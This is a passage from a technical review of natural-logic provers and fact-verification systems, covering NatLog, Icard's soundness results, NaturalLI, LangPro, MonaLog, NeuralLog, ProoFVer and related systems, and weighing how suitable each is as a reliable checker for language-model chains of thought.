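When MacCartney and Manning joined randomly drawn relations in computer experiments, it took an average of only five joins to reach total ignorance, the state in which all seven relations are possible. Long proofs can avoid this because their edits are not random. A hundred moves to a broader term, all in upward positions, still join to give forward entailment. Badly chosen edits lose information, and Icard (2012), in *Inclusion and Exclusion in Natural Language*, gives a case with only two. "Some squid" entails "some cephalopod" in one step. If a proof first replaces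 "squid" with "octopus", it gets independence, and then replacing "octopus" with "cephalopod" cannot recover the entailment.

The order of the edits can also matter. MacCartney derives "James Dean didn't dance without pants" from "Jimmy Dean refused to move without blue jeans" in seven edits. Two orders give forward entailment. A third inserts "not" before deleting "refuse to", producing "James Dean did refuse not to move without blue jeans". Inserting "not" usually gives negation, but under "refuse" it gives only alternation. Deleting "refuse to" then gives a second alternation. Joining the two alternations doesn't determine a single relation, and after the next edit any of the seven relations is possible.

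A checker that tries only one sequence of edits will therefore reject some valid steps. This lowers its recall but not its precision. It can recover some of that recall by trying other sequences and accepting the step if any of them gives equivalence or forward entailment, provided the rules are sound. Checking a chain of thought one step at a time also helps, because each step starts a fresh proof and information has to be preserved only from that step's premise to its conclusion.

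### NatLog

MacCartney and Manning implemented the method in a program called NatLog, which first parses both sentences. It then takes the edits from human annotators or another program and puts them in order, with ordinary deletions and replacements first, then edits that involve words like "not", and ordinary insertions last. A classifier trained on hand-labelled examples predicts the lexical relation of each edit. Its evidence includes similarity of spelling, which helps it match variants of the same name, and WordNet, a database of word meanings. Finally, NatLog projects and joins the relations by rule.

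MacCartney and Manning tested NatLog on FraCaS, a set of 346 inference problems that linguists wrote to cover particular features of language. They left out the problems with more than one premise, about 44% of the set, because the method has no general way to combine premises. On the rest, NatLog chose correctly among entailment, contradiction and neither in 70% of cases. Its precision was 89%, so about one in nine of the entailments it predicted did not hold. It did best on quantifiers, where it missed only one problem, and poorly in four sections on topics the theory does not cover, such as ellipsis. In the other five sections, which make up about 60% of the problems, its accuracy was 87%.

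RTE3, a test set from a 2007 competition, has longer and more natural premises, and the task is only to decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis. NatLog's accuracy was 59%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Many of the problems depend on paraphrase or reasoning about time, which NatLog was not designed to handle. Its precision was still comparatively high, and adding NatLog to Stanford's existing inference system raised that system's accuracy by 4%.

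These results suggest that natural logic can be cautious and useful on the sentences it covers, but a precision of 89% is too low for a checker whose verdicts nobody reviews. Such a checker would also have to drop some of NatLog's shortcuts. For example, NatLog treats changes of tense as equivalences because the competition's rules were to ignore tense. A checker with this shortcut would accept "Ann lived in Paris, so Ann lives in Paris".

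### Are the rules sound?

MacCartney and Manning wrote in 2009 that they "lack any formal guarantee of soundness". Different orders of edits might give incompatible results. An anonymous reviewer gave an example with an invented adverb, "X-ly", which adds nothing to the meaning of a verb but is downward. To get from "John runs X-ly" to "John moves", we can delete "X-ly" and then replace "runs" with "moves", which gives forward entailment. If we replace the verb first, "X-ly" reverses the relation and we get reverse entailment.

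MacCartney replied that no known word behaves like this, and that anyone demanding a proof of soundness would misunderstand natural logic, which is a model of informal reasoning. That may be reasonable for a competition program, but anyone relying on a checker needs to know whether its rules can produce a wrong verdict.

Icard's 2012 paper settles this for a formal version of the method. It makes two changes to the relations. Alternation now requires only that x and y do not overlap, so negation becomes a special case of it, and independence means simply that nothing is known. Every join then has a single answer. Icard also derives the signatures from four properties that a function f may have:

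- additive: f(x or y) = f(x) or f(y), as with "some";
- multiplicative: f(x and y) = f(x) and f(y), as with the predicate of "every";
- anti-additive: f(x or y) = f(x) and f(y), as with "no";
- anti-multiplicative: f(x and y) = f(x) or f(y), as with the predicate of "not every".

"Not" has both of the "anti" properties. The entries in the signature table follow from these equations and an assumption that rules out trivial cases. For example, "Everyone was early and late" means the same as "Everyone was early and everyone was late". Nobody can be both early and late, so if there is at least one person, "Everyone was early" and "Everyone was late" exclude each other.

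Exclusion can also be written with ≤ alone, since "cat" excludes "dog" exactly when cat ≤ non-dog. Icard accepts this but argues that the new signatures would still be necessary, because the upward mark cannot distinguish "some" from "at least two". Both are upward in both arguments, but only "some" is additive. If exactly one person sang and exactly one other person danced, then "at least two people sang or danced" is true, but "at least two people sang" and "at least two people danced" are both false.

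Grammar provides some independent evidence for these properties. The phrase "in years" sounds right in "No scholar has written about it in years" but wrong after "few scholars", although "no" and "few" are both downward in the predicate. Icard, following the linguist Frans Zwarts, explains this difference by the fact that "no" is anti-additive and "few" is not.

Icard proves that every relation the calculus derives holds in all models in which the assumptions are true. One derivation starts from "Every job that involves a giant squid is dangerous". Replacing "dangerous" with "safe" gives alternation, widening "giant squid" to "cephalopod" gives reverse entailment, and replacing "every" with "not every" gives negation. Joining these three relations gives forward entailment, so the sentence entails "Not every job that involves a cephalopod is safe", assuming that some job involves a giant squid.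 Making the edits in any order gives the same result.

The theorem also shows that the contradiction with "X-ly" comes from a false dictionary entry, not from the rules. If the adverb adds nothing, then "runs X-ly" means "runs" and "moves X-ly" means "moves", so the adverb preserves the order between them. It could also be downward only if "runs" and "moves" meant the same thing. NatLog could still contain such a false entry, because it stores the effect of deleting a word separately from the word's signature. Icard's calculus is not complete, and the inferences it misses include de Morgan's laws for quantifiers.

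In *Synthetic logic*, Djalali (2014) proved soundness and completeness for a smaller system based on the join table. The system keeps six of the seven relations, dropping independence, and leaves out the indeterminate joins. Djalali added rules for complements and for reversing a relation, so that "Dane ⊏ dog" yields "non-dog ⊏ non-Dane". Given a consistent list of relations between words, the system can derive every relation in its language that follows from the list. It does not cover projection, so the completeness result does not extend to how relations between words carry over to the sentences that contain them.

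A program can contain the wrong tables even when there is a proof on paper. Linglib (2026) is a library of linguistic theories written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Its *Natural Logic Relations and Entailment Signatures* defines the seven relations, Icard's signatures, and the operations of joining and projecting. It also includes theorems about how these fit together, for example that projecting through two functions in turn gives the same result as projecting through their combination.

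But the joins themselves are definitions written by hand, and the documentation lists no theorem that derives them from sets. In the version stored in April 2026, 12 of the 25 joins in the table above differ from Icard's. Some of these 12 only lose information, but others are false. For instance, Linglib joins reverse entailment with alternation to get alternation. "Animal" is broader than "cat" and "cat" excludes "dog", so by this join "animal" would exclude "dog", and a checker built on the table would accept "Rex is an animal, so Rex is not a dog". Lean did not catch the error because a wrong definition breaks no rule of proof. Linglib's developers present the library as an experiment and ask readers to report inaccuracies. Anyone building a checker on it should first prove each join in Lean from the set definitions of the relations, which is a small task for a table of this size.

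## Provers that search for natural-logic proofs

A correct join table lets a program work out what a sequence of edits proves, but something has to find the edits first. Checking a proof is quick because the program looks at each edit once, whereas finding one can take much longer. If ten edits are possible at every step, there are 100,000 sequences of five edits, and perhaps only a few lead from the premise to the conclusion.

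A chain of thought gives premises and conclusions but not the edits that turn the premises into the conclusions. Unless a language model also writes the proof, a checker for ordinary text has to search for one. A failed search is harder to interpret than a rejected proof, which contains a line that breaks a rule. The search can fail on a valid step because the program misparsed a sentence, lacked the relation between two words or ran out of time.

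NatLog did not find its own edits, but later provers search for the whole proof themselves.

### NaturalLI

Angeli and Manning (2014) built *NaturalLI* to decide whether a sentence such as "Not all birds can fly" is true, given 270 million short sentences that another program had extracted from Wikipedia and other web pages. Trying each stored sentence as a premise would take too long, so *NaturalLI* starts from the new sentence and edits it one word at a time until it reaches a stored one.

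For example, it can refute "No carnivores eat animals" if the store contains "The cat ate a mouse". Read from the premise to the conclusion, the proof is:

| Sentence | Relation after projection | Verdict so far |
|---|---|---|
| The cat ate a mouse | (stored premise) | entailed |
| The cat ate an animal | ⊏ | entailed |
| The cat eats animals | ≡ (ignoring tense and number) | entailed |
| The carnivores eat animals | ⊏ | entailed |
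| No carnivores eat animals | ^ | contradicted |

The program tracks the verdict with a finite automaton, a device that is always in one of a fixed number of states and changes state according to its input. The inputs here are the projected relations. One might expect to need seven states, one for each relation that a join can produce, but Angeli and Manning found that three are enough:

| State before the edit | ≡ | ⊏ | ⊐ | ^ | ∣ | ⌣ | # |
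|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| entailed | entailed | entailed | unknown | contradicted | contradicted | unknown | unknown |
| contradicted | contradicted | unknown | contradicted | entailed | unknown | entailed | unknown |
| unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |

This does not change the final verdict, because relations with the same verdict still share a verdict after any further edit. For example, negation and alternation both mean contradiction. Joining negation with another negation gives equivalence, while joining alternation with negation gives forward entailment, and both results mean entailment. In the Stimpy proof, the automaton moves to "contradicted" when "dog" replaces "cat", returns to "entailed" when "not" is inserted, and stays there when "poodle" replaces "dog". Once the automaton reaches "unknown", it stays there after any further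 edit.

When searching backwards, the program can't yet determine how the sentence it is editing relates to the premise, because it hasn't found the premise. During the search it therefore treats negation, alternation and cover alike, as switches between "entailed" and "contradicted", and then rescores each completed path. Trying the whole vocabulary at every position would be impractical, so the program inserts only words that occur at a similar place in some stored sentence. If the store contains "Fluffy cats have tails", the program may try "fluffy" in front of "cats like boxes".

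NaturalLI can also make edits that are only probably safe. It can replace a word with one that occurs in similar contexts, for instance, and treat the two as equivalent. Each kind of edit has a cost, which the program learns from examples of true and false sentences. If a path with total cost c ends in "entailed", the program estimates the probability that the new sentence is true as

p = 1/2 + 1/(1 + eᶜ)

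A path with no penalty gets a probability of 1, and one with a very large penalty gets little more than 1/2, which is about as good as a guess. In a test on 689 true and 689 false everyday facts, this method found 49% of the true ones with a precision of 91%. Searching the store for the exact sentence found only 12%.

The costs are learned, while the relations and the automaton are symbolic. To check proofs, one would turn off the uncertain edits, as Angeli and Manning did for the FraCaS problems. On the 75 problems in the three sections that suit the method, NaturalLI had 89% accuracy, 89% precision and 94% recall. NatLog had the same precision and recall. Neither test was blind, since the problems and their answers were already public.

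NaturalLI does not have a full parse of each sentence during the search, which limits the edits it can safely make. "Jack saw Jill is playing" entails "Jill is playing", but "Jill saw Jack is playing" does not. Both inferences delete "Jack" and "saw", so the program cannot distinguish them by their edits. Angeli and Manning chose to forbid deleting "saw", which blocks both the invalid inference and the valid one.

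NaturalLI starts each proof from a single stored sentence, which is a more serious limit for chains of thought. It cannot combine "Every dog in the yard barked" with "Rex is a dog in the yard" to conclude that Rex barked.

### LangPro

LangPro, a prover by the computational linguist Lasha Abzianidze, can combine premises because it uses a different kind of proof. To show that premises entail a hypothesis, it searches for a situation in which the premises are true and the hypothesis is false. If every attempt leads to a contradiction, no such situation exists, so the hypothesis follows. Logicians call the record of such a search a tableau, and LangPro builds on a tableau system for natural logic that Reinhard Muskens proposed in 2010.

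*A Tableau Prover for Natural Logic and Language* (Abzianidze, 2015) gives the example "Not all birds fly, so some bird does not fly". Suppose the premise is true and the conclusion is false. The premise implies that something, call it c, is a bird and doesn't fly. Since the conclusion is false, either c is not a bird or c flies. Both options contradict what the premise implies about c, so the inference is valid.

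Each option is a branch of the tableau, and a branch closes when it contains a contradiction. A proof succeeds if all branches close. LangPro can show that sentences contradict each other in the same way, by assuming that all of them are true. Abzianidze (2017), in *LANGPRO*, uses this to prove that "Several pugs bark" and "Every dog which barks is vicious" together contradict "No pug is evil". The tableau begins:

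1. Several pugs bark. (premise)
2. Every dog which barks is vicious. (premise)
3. No pug is evil. (hypothesis, assumed true)
4. c is a pug. (from 1)
5. c barks. (from 1)

Line 2 now gives two options: either c is not a dog which barks, or c is vicious. The first option splits again, because c might fail to bark or fail to be a dog. If c is vicious, line 3 leaves two more options, that c is not a pug or that c is not evil. The tableau therefore has four branches:

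| What the branch adds about c | Why it closes |
|---|---|
| c does not bark | contradicts line 5 |
| c is not a dog | contradicts line 4, because pugs are dogs |
| c is vicious and is not a pug | contradicts line 4 |
| c is vicious and is not evil | contradicts itself, if whatever is vicious is evil |

The last branch closes only because LangPro's knowledge base lists "vicious" as narrower than "evil", but many people would call a dog vicious without calling it evil. LangPro takes most of its lexical relations from WordNet and does not work out which sense of a word a sentence uses. It accepts a relation that holds between any of the words' senses, although a user can restrict it to the most frequent senses. The proof still shows the doubtful relation on its own line, where a reader can find and reject it.

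Before building a tableau, LangPro turns each sentence into a logical form that stays close to the wording, such as "no pug (be evil)". A trained parser analyses the sentence, and hand-written rules then correct the parser's typical mistakes and rewrite words like "nobody" as "no person". The tableau rules, about 80 in 2017, are also written by hand, so the parser is the main learned part. A sentence with several quantifiers can have more than one logical form. For simplicity, the prover uses only one, so it may fail to prove a valid step that depends on another reading.

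LangPro builds one tableau to test for entailment and another to test for contradiction. If exactly one closes, it gives the corresponding verdict. If neither closes, it answers "neutral", meaning that the premises neither entail nor contradict the hypothesis. It also answers "neutral" if both close, which happens when the premises contradict each other. In standard logic, contradictory premises entail everything, so any step from them counts as valid, even if its conclusion is irrelevant. LangPro's answer is probably more useful for checking a chain of thought, but reporting the contradiction would be better still.

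By default, LangPro stops work on a tableau after 400 rule applications. It prioritizes rules that do not create new branches, which keeps the search short. With a limit of 50 and the sentences already parsed, it classified 100 short problems in 3.5 seconds on an eight-processor machine. Speed is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle to using it as a checker.

LangPro's accuracy is 87% on the FraCaS sections that researchers commonly use. Abzianidze used FraCaS sentences while developing the rules, so this isn't a blind test either.

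### High precision, limited recall

A larger test is SICK, a 2014 set of about 10,000 sentence pairs that people labelled as entailment, contradiction or neutral. The sentences are short descriptions of scenes, such as "A man is playing guitar next to a drummer", so they are simpler than most steps in a chain of thought.

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2019) used SICK to test how well a very simple natural-logic prover, *MonaLog*, could do. MonaLog first uses a trained parser to mark each word's polarity. The remaining steps are symbolic. The program generates new sentences from the premise by making replacements that preserve truth, at most two in a row by default, and checks whether the hypothesis is among these sentences. To generate contradictions, it exchanges "some" and "no" or negates the main verb. If the hypothesis matches none of the generated entailments or contradictions, the program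 answers "neutral".

Chen, Gao and Moss (2021), in *NeuralLog*, compare these provers with their own system, which combines rules with neural networks, and with BERT, an early neural language model:

| System on SICK | Year | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangPro | 2015–17 | 98.0% | 58.1% | 81.4% |
| LangPro, with learning from training problems | 2020 | 94.3% | 67.9% | 84.4% |
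| MonaLog | 2019 | 83.8% | 70.7% | 77.2% |
| MonaLog with BERT | 2019 | 83.2% | 85.5% | 85.4% |
| BERT alone | 2019 | 86.8% | 85.4% | 86.7% |
| NeuralLog | 2021 | 88.0% | 87.6% | 90.3% |

The precision figures for LangPro and MonaLog in this table measure different things, so MonaLog's much lower figure doesn't show that it is less reliable. LangPro's figure covers only its verdicts of entailment and contradiction, while MonaLog's is an average over all three verdicts, including "neutral", which it gives whenever it fails to find a proof. For entailment alone, Hu and colleagues report that MonaLog has a precision of 97.8% and a recall of 46.7%. These are the relevant figures for a checker that accepts a step only after finding that the premises entail the conclusion. MonaLog would have accepted fewer than half of the valid inferences, but almost everything it accepted would have been valid.

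This pattern arises because a proof needs every link, so a single missing word relation or unfamiliar construction can prevent it. A program with sound rules can prove a false conclusion only if an input is wrong and that input fits into a complete path to the hypothesis. Most gaps and mistakes therefore lead to a missing proof. MonaLog at first could not get from "A man is playing guitar next to a drummer" to "A guitar is being played by a man next to a drummer", because replacing words cannot turn an active sentence into a passive one. Hu and colleagues added a program that rewrites passive sentences as active ones, which recovers some of these cases.

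About 27% of the SICK sentence pairs that MonaLog labeled "neutral" were labeled entailment or contradiction in the dataset. A checker built on MonaLog should therefore report steps it labels "neutral" as unproved rather than invalid.

Wider coverage tends to lower precision. The 2020 version of LangPro, which adjusts its knowledge after mistakes on training problems, raised recall by almost ten percentage points. But the share of wrong verdicts among its entailments and contradictions rose from about 2% to almost 6%. The later version still has a slightly higher F₀.₅ score, at 0.87 against 0.86, but someone who never reviews accepted steps might reasonably prefer the earlier one.

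Some of the measured errors are mistakes in SICK itself. The dataset labels "A man is folding a tortilla" and "A man is unfolding a tortilla" as neutral, but "A man is playing a guitar" and "A man is not playing a guitar" as a contradiction. Either label makes sense, depending on whether both sentences are about the same man, but the dataset doesn't choose one consistently. When Hu and colleagues used a partly corrected version, MonaLog's precision on contradictions rose from 80% to 95%. LangPro is reliable enough that *A Pure Logic-Based Approach to Natural Reasoning* (Abzianidze, 2015) uses it to find doubtful problems in the dataset. Abzianidze puts average human performance on SICK at around 84%, so small differences between the most accurate systems mean little.

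High precision on SICK also does not show that a prover's shortcuts are safe elsewhere. MonaLog treats two sentences as equivalent if they differ only in "a", "be" or "-ing". Taken literally, this would equate "Few dogs bark" with "A few dogs bark". Both MonaLog and NeuralLog also assume that "most" entails "many", although if two of Ann's three dogs barked, most of her dogs barked, but two is hardly many. Such cases may be rare in descriptions of scenes, but a checker should not use either shortcut.

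### What a neural network adds

A neural network can raise a prover's recall, but its effect on the prover's reliability depends on what the network does. If the network only suggests where to search, every line of the proof is still checked against the rules, but its mistakes can end up in the result if it supplies a line or gives the verdict itself.

Hu and colleagues combined MonaLog with BERT by using MonaLog's verdict when it finds an entailment or contradiction, and BERT's verdict otherwise. On the corrected data, the combined system was 86.0% accurate, compared with 85.0% for BERT alone, but on the original data it did slightly worse than BERT. The combined system's recall is much higher than MonaLog's because BERT can answer without a proof. A checker of this kind would need to record which system gave each verdict so that users could tell which accepted steps have a proof.

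In NeuralLog, a neural network supplies some of the proof's steps. The program searches for a path of edits from the premise to the hypothesis. Symbolic rules, with lexical relations from WordNet and another database, handle replacements, insertions and deletions according to polarity. The network handles rewordings that these rules do not cover. It scores pairs of phrases and accepts a pair as paraphrases if the score is above 0.85. In one example, the premise describes a motorcyclist "with a red helmet" who rides a "blue motorcycle" down the road, and the hypothesis is "A motorcyclist is riding a motorbike along a roadway". The rules delete "with a red helmet" and "blue", and the network accepts "along a roadway" for "down the road".

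NeuralLog also uses a second network to guide the search. It measures how close each new sentence is in meaning to the hypothesis, and the program continues from the closest ones. An error in this measurement can make the program miss a proof, but it cannot make the program accept an invalid edit. The program can accept an invalid edit if the paraphrase network wrongly matches two phrases. Chen and colleagues list "are holding fishing poles" and "are holding tools used for fishing" among the pairs that network successfully matched. The first entails the second, but they are not equivalent, since a fishing net is also a tool used for fishing. If the program treats them as equivalent, it can also make the replacement after "no", and wrongly infer "No men are holding tools used for fishing" from "No men are holding fishing poles".

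NeuralLog's accuracy on SICK falls from 90.3% to 71.4% without the paraphrase network, and to 74.7% without the monotonicity rules. The rules help most with downward inferences. On MED, a set of 5,382 problems about monotonicity, NeuralLog got 93.9% of the downward inferences right, compared with 22.8% for BERT. This gap shows that a network trained on ordinary NLI data could miss a regularity that a few rules capture, but it is weak evidence about current language models, which have improved greatly since then.

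Vargas Guzmán, Szymanik and Malicki (2025), in *Hybrid Models for Natural Language Reasoning*, use the network only to guide the search. Their prover handles only the four kinds of sentence found in traditional syllogisms, as in "All owls are birds", "No owls are fish", "Some birds are owls" and "Some birds are not owls". It can chain any number of these together, and it can prove a hypothesis by contradiction. The rules are sound and complete for this language, and the prover tries every possibility before giving up, so a failed search shows that the hypothesis does not follow from the premises.

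The search is difficult because there are so many possibilities. The test problems have about 40 premises on average, most of them irrelevant to any given hypothesis. Vargas Guzmán and colleagues trained language models to pick out the premises that a proof needs and to suggest which contradiction to look for. The symbolic prover first tries the selected premises and, if it finds no proof, starts again with the full set, so a bad suggestion slows the search but cannot change the answer.

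Without help, the prover needed a geometric mean of about 500,000 steps (10^5.7) per proof. With a language model's suggestions, it needed about 250. Models trained without the shortest chains of "all" sentences chose premises less accurately, but still reduced the number to between 500 and 1,300. Precision and recall did not fall. However, the test sentences all follow fixed patterns with invented words, so the prover never has to parse free text or decide whether one ordinary word is narrower in meaning than another.

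The guarantee also depends on checking, before the search begins, that every selected premise is among those given, and discarding any that is not. When the language models chose wrongly, they often invented premises. Vargas Guzmán and colleagues define the selected premises as a subset of the given ones, so an implementation has to enforce that restriction. Otherwise the prover could build a valid proof from an invented premise, and the checker would accept a step that is not grounded.

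## Language models that write natural-logic proofs

NeuralLog's networks supply some lines of a proof and guide the search for the rest. A language model can also write the whole proof, which makes the search unnecessary. *ProoFVer* (Krishna, Riedel and Vlachos, 2021) does this for fact verification, the task of deciding whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or does not contain enough information to decide. This task has the same form as NLI, with the evidence as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis.

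The task is close to a step checker's, but a network writes every line, including the relations that earlier provers took mostly from rules and databases. A program can compute the verdict from those lines, but it can't check whether they are correct.

### How ProoFVer works

ProoFVer's language model writes a proof as a series of triples, each containing a short span of the claim, a span of the evidence, and the relation between them. The relation runs from the evidence to the claim, so forward entailment means the claim's span follows from the evidence's. The model uses six of the seven relations, replacing cover, which is rare, with independence.

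An automaton then reads the relations in order. It is the one from NaturalLI with its states renamed, and it starts at "supported". In Krishna and colleagues' main example, the claim describes something as a short story and the evidence describes it as a novel:

| Triple | Relation | Verdict so far |
|---|---|---|
| The opening words of the claim and a matching span | equivalence | supported |
| "short story" and "novel" | alternation | refuted |
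| The closing words of the claim and a matching span | equivalence | refuted |

If the evidence had read "is not a short story", the relation would have been negation, with the same result.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and ProoFVer uses constrained decoding to restrict which tokens it can choose at each point. Inside a claim span, the model can only copy the next words of the claim, without skipping any. Inside an evidence span, it can only copy consecutive words from the evidence, and then it must write a relation. Every proof is therefore well formed, and the model cannot invent a quotation to support its verdict.

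The evidence spans can come from different sentences, so ProoFVer can combine premises, which NaturalLI could not. On claims that need several sentences of evidence, ProoFVer was right 67% of the time, compared with 60% for a version that judged each sentence separately and took a majority vote.

But ProoFVer has no projection step, so its network has to write relations that are already projected. Suppose the evidence is "No poodle barked" and the claim is "No dog barked". "Poodle" is narrower than "dog", so a network that compares only these words will write forward entailment, and the automaton will output "supported". Because "no" is downward, the right relation is reverse entailment, which gives "not enough information". The automaton cannot detect the mistake because its input contains only the relations, not the words.

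### Training on proofs that nobody wrote

ProoFVer learned from FEVER, a set of about 185,000 claims that annotators made by altering facts from Wikipedia. FEVER gives the right verdict for each claim but no proof, so Krishna and colleagues generated proofs automatically:

1. One program splits the claim into spans, and another matches each span with similar words in the evidence.
2. Rules and databases propose relations. Identical spans get equivalence, and an extra "not" gives negation. WordNet supplies relations between ordinary words, and a database called Wikidata supplies them for names. For example, *Rashomon* and *Inception* get alternation because they are different things of the same kind.
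3. Where a relation is still missing, the program tries all six and discards every sequence that does not lead the automaton to the known verdict.
4. The program chooses among the remaining sequences using records of how the annotators had altered each fact, for instance by negating it or making it more specific.

The known verdict is a weak test of a proof. Three triples allow 6³ = 216 sequences of relations, of which 20 end in "supported" and 28 in "refuted". Knowing that the short-story claim is false therefore leaves 28 candidates, nearly all of them wrong. The rules in step 2 usually fill most of the gaps, and in 94% of claims only two sequences remained after step 3. Even two can be a problem, because if one relation is missing and all the others are equivalences, both equivalence and forward entailment give "supported". A network that learns to label "poodle" and "dog" as equivalent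 will also accept the invalid inference from "dog" to "poodle".

When Krishna and colleagues left out step 4 and picked one of the remaining sequences arbitrarily, accuracy on FEVER's development set fell from 80% to 58%. Accuracy therefore depended heavily on the annotators' records, and few other datasets include similar records. A classifier that predicted the alterations could replace most of this information, but it needed 60,000 labelled examples to restore accuracy to about 79%.

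Even with step 4, many of the relations that ProoFVer writes are wrong. Aly, Strong and Vlachos (2023), in *QA-NatVer*, asked people to judge 114 relations in proofs for 20 claims, some by ProoFVer and some by their own system. Of ProoFVer's relations, 63.4% were judged correct. In a larger automatic check, ProoFVer chose a relation other than equivalence for 16.3% of the pairs of identical spans. In one proof, it failed to mark "Highway" and "Highway" as equivalent but still correctly refuted the claim.

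This can happen because different relations often have the same effect on the automaton. For example, once the verdict is "refuted", both equivalence and reverse entailment leave it unchanged. Aly and colleagues suspect that ProoFVer learned shortcuts to the right verdict from the automatically generated proofs. This may not matter much for a fact-checking competition, but a reader who wants to inspect the reasoning would find an error in about one relation in three.

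### What ProoFVer achieved

A version of ProoFVer had the highest accuracy on FEVER's public ranking at the time, 79.5%. An ordinary classifier by Dominik Stammbach that found evidence the same way got 79.2%, so writing a proof made little difference to accuracy.

The gain was larger on Symmetric FEVER, a test set designed to catch models that guess the verdict from the claim's wording alone. ProoFVer was right on 81.70% of these claims, 13.21 percentage points more than the next best system. This lead disappeared when Krishna and colleagues gave all the systems further training on similar claims, after which they all scored between 85% and 86%. However, ProoFVer's accuracy on the original FEVER claims fell by less than three points after this training, compared with more than nine for the other systems. Proofs are not necessary for this kind of robustness, since Aly and colleagues later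 got 83% on Symmetric FEVER from a classifier trained on general NLI data and only 32 FEVER claims.

ProoFVer's verdicts were also less sensitive to extra evidence. Krishna and colleagues measured how often extra evidence changed a verdict of "supported" or "refuted", which they call the stability error rate. It was 5.73% for the version of ProoFVer that used Stammbach's method of finding evidence, and 9.36% for Stammbach's classifier.

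In another experiment, 15 people tried to predict ProoFVer's verdicts. They were right 81.67% of the time when they saw its proofs, with the relations written as English phrases, and 69.44% of the time when they saw only the evidence. The proofs made almost no difference when the verdict was "not enough information", partly because people filled the gaps from their own knowledge. The experiment measured only whether people could predict the verdict, so correctly predicting a wrong verdict from a wrong proof counted as a success.

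### Asking a model about each relation

QA-NatVer, Aly and colleagues' system, needs far fewer training proofs. It uses a language model that can already follow instructions and prompts it with a yes-or-no question for each relation, such as "Is X a paraphrase of Y?" or "Does X exclude Y?". QA-NatVer then chooses the relation with the most confident "yes", or independence if every answer is "no".

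QA-NatVer reached 64% accuracy on FEVER with 32 hand-written training proofs, and 70% with a larger language model. ProoFVer reached only 36% with the same 32 proofs, although the fully trained version reached 78.5% in this comparison. The people who judged the 114 relations rated 87.8% of those from QA-NatVer as correct. QA-NatVer therefore wrote better proofs than the fully trained ProoFVer despite its lower accuracy, so accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of the reasoning.

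QA-NatVer also tries different ways of dividing the claim, merging up to four neighbouring spans. This addresses a weakness seen in ProoFVer, which failed on the claim that the television series *Psych* "is neither a drama nor comedy" when the evidence described it as a comedy drama. ProoFVer put "neither" and "nor" in separate spans and labelled both as negations. The second negation cancelled the first, so the automaton output "supported".

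With the phrase divided this way, better labels would still not have been enough to refute the claim. Going from "a drama and a comedy" to "a comedy but not a drama" is alternation, and so is going from there to "neither". Two alternations lead the automaton to "not enough information". If the whole phrase is one span, a single alternation gives the right answer, "refuted", but a longer span leaves more of the reasoning to the network.

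QA-NatVer chooses among the candidate proofs by adding two scores. The first is the model's average confidence in the relations. The second is the model's direct estimate, from the whole claim and all the evidence, of how likely the proof's verdict is to be right. Leaving out the second score lowered accuracy by 3.7 points. The automaton still computes the verdict from the chosen proof, but the choice of proof depends partly on the model's direct estimate of that verdict.

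### Adding arithmetic

Checking a claim against a table often requires counting or adding, which a proof that only compares phrases cannot do. *TabVer* (Aly and Vlachos, 2024) extends the method to tables by including calculations in the proof. For the claim that the Spanish district of Ortegal had a population larger than 12,000 in 2018, TabVer generates a question about the total population. A language model extracts four figures from the table and writes out their sum, 12,238. Another model then compares "larger than 12,000" with "SUM 12,238" and labels the pair as forward entailment. Constrained decoding ensures that the extracted numbers occur in the table and that the calculation is a permitted type.

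Aly and Vlachos also had to decide how numbers fit the seven relations. They normally treat "2 goals" and "5 goals" as alternation, because someone who scored exactly five did not score exactly two. In downward positions, however, numbers tend to mean "at least", so "Everybody who scored 2 goals received a bonus" entails "Everybody who scored 5 goals received a bonus".

With 64 training examples, TabVer was 71.4% accurate on claims about Wikipedia tables. A classifier based on the same language model got 68.0%, and Binder, a system that translates claims into database queries, got 62.7%. Answering "refuted" every time would get 61.7%, which makes these figures less impressive. In a sample of 160 claims, TabVer chose the right calculation 76% of the time, about as often as Binder. TabVer's rate was only 46% on claims that required counting.

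TabVer reads its proofs from left to right, so the order of the facts in a claim can change the verdict. One example is the claim that Ortegal had three municipalities and a population larger than 12,000. The table lists four municipalities, so the relation is alternation, which moves the automaton to "refuted". The forward entailment for the population then moves it to "not enough information". If the claim mentioned the population first, the verdict would be "refuted".

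To avoid this, TabVer splits the claim into separate statements and writes a proof for each. It refutes the claim if it refutes any statement, and supports the claim only if it supports every statement. In one test, accuracy fell from 72% to 66% without the splitting. But splitting is itself an inference that can fail. For example, "No dog barked and howled" can be true when one dog barked and another howled, although "No dog barked" and "No dog howled" are both false. A language model does the splitting, and the automaton cannot check it.

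Some of TabVer's proofs also contain too little reasoning. Aly and Vlachos discuss the inference from "Not all birds fly" to "Some birds do not fly", which LangPro proves by deriving a contradiction. TabVer can at best pair "Not all" with "Some do not" and label them equivalent. The verdict is right, but the proof doesn't explain why the two phrases are equivalent.

### Doing without training proofs

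*Zero-Shot Fact Verification via Natural Logic and Large Language Models* (Strong, Aly and Vlachos, 2024) describes Zero-NatVer, a system that uses no training proofs. The system prompts a general language model to split the claim, match each part with evidence and explain the match. It then prompts the model with ten differently worded questions about each relation and averages the answers.

The explanations matter because two short spans may not contain enough context. One claim is that *Oliver Twist* "was published before" *The Pickwick Papers*. Zero-NatVer matches these words with the two publication dates, 1837 and 1836, and adds in the explanation that *Oliver Twist* came later. A keyword search finds "refutes" in the explanation, so the system considers only negation, reverse entailment and alternation. If the search had found "supports", the system would have considered only equivalence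 and forward entailment.

This improved average accuracy by almost seven points, but it moves part of the reasoning out of the proof. The date comparison happens in the explanation, which Strong and colleagues do not count as part of the proof. If the explanations for all the spans contain "supports", the automaton can reach only one verdict unless the questions find no relation for some span, so the explanations largely determine the verdict before the system chooses any relations.

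When several relations pass the test, Zero-NatVer uses a fixed order of preference that starts with equivalence and negation. Strong and colleagues chose this order partly to avoid entering the "not enough information" state by mistake, since the automaton cannot leave it. This order is the reverse of what a step checker needs, because a step checker should favour precision over recall.

On four English datasets, Zero-NatVer's average accuracy was 59.9%, compared with 51.0% for QA-NatVer using the same language model without training on proofs. Asking that model directly for a verdict gave 62.7%, although direct answers were more accurate than Zero-NatVer on only two of the four datasets. Strong and colleagues note that the model may have seen some of the test data during its training, which could inflate the figure for direct answers. Still, these results give no reason to expect that a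 proof will make a language model's verdict more accurate, and the reason to want one is that people can inspect it.

### When the verdict comes before the proof

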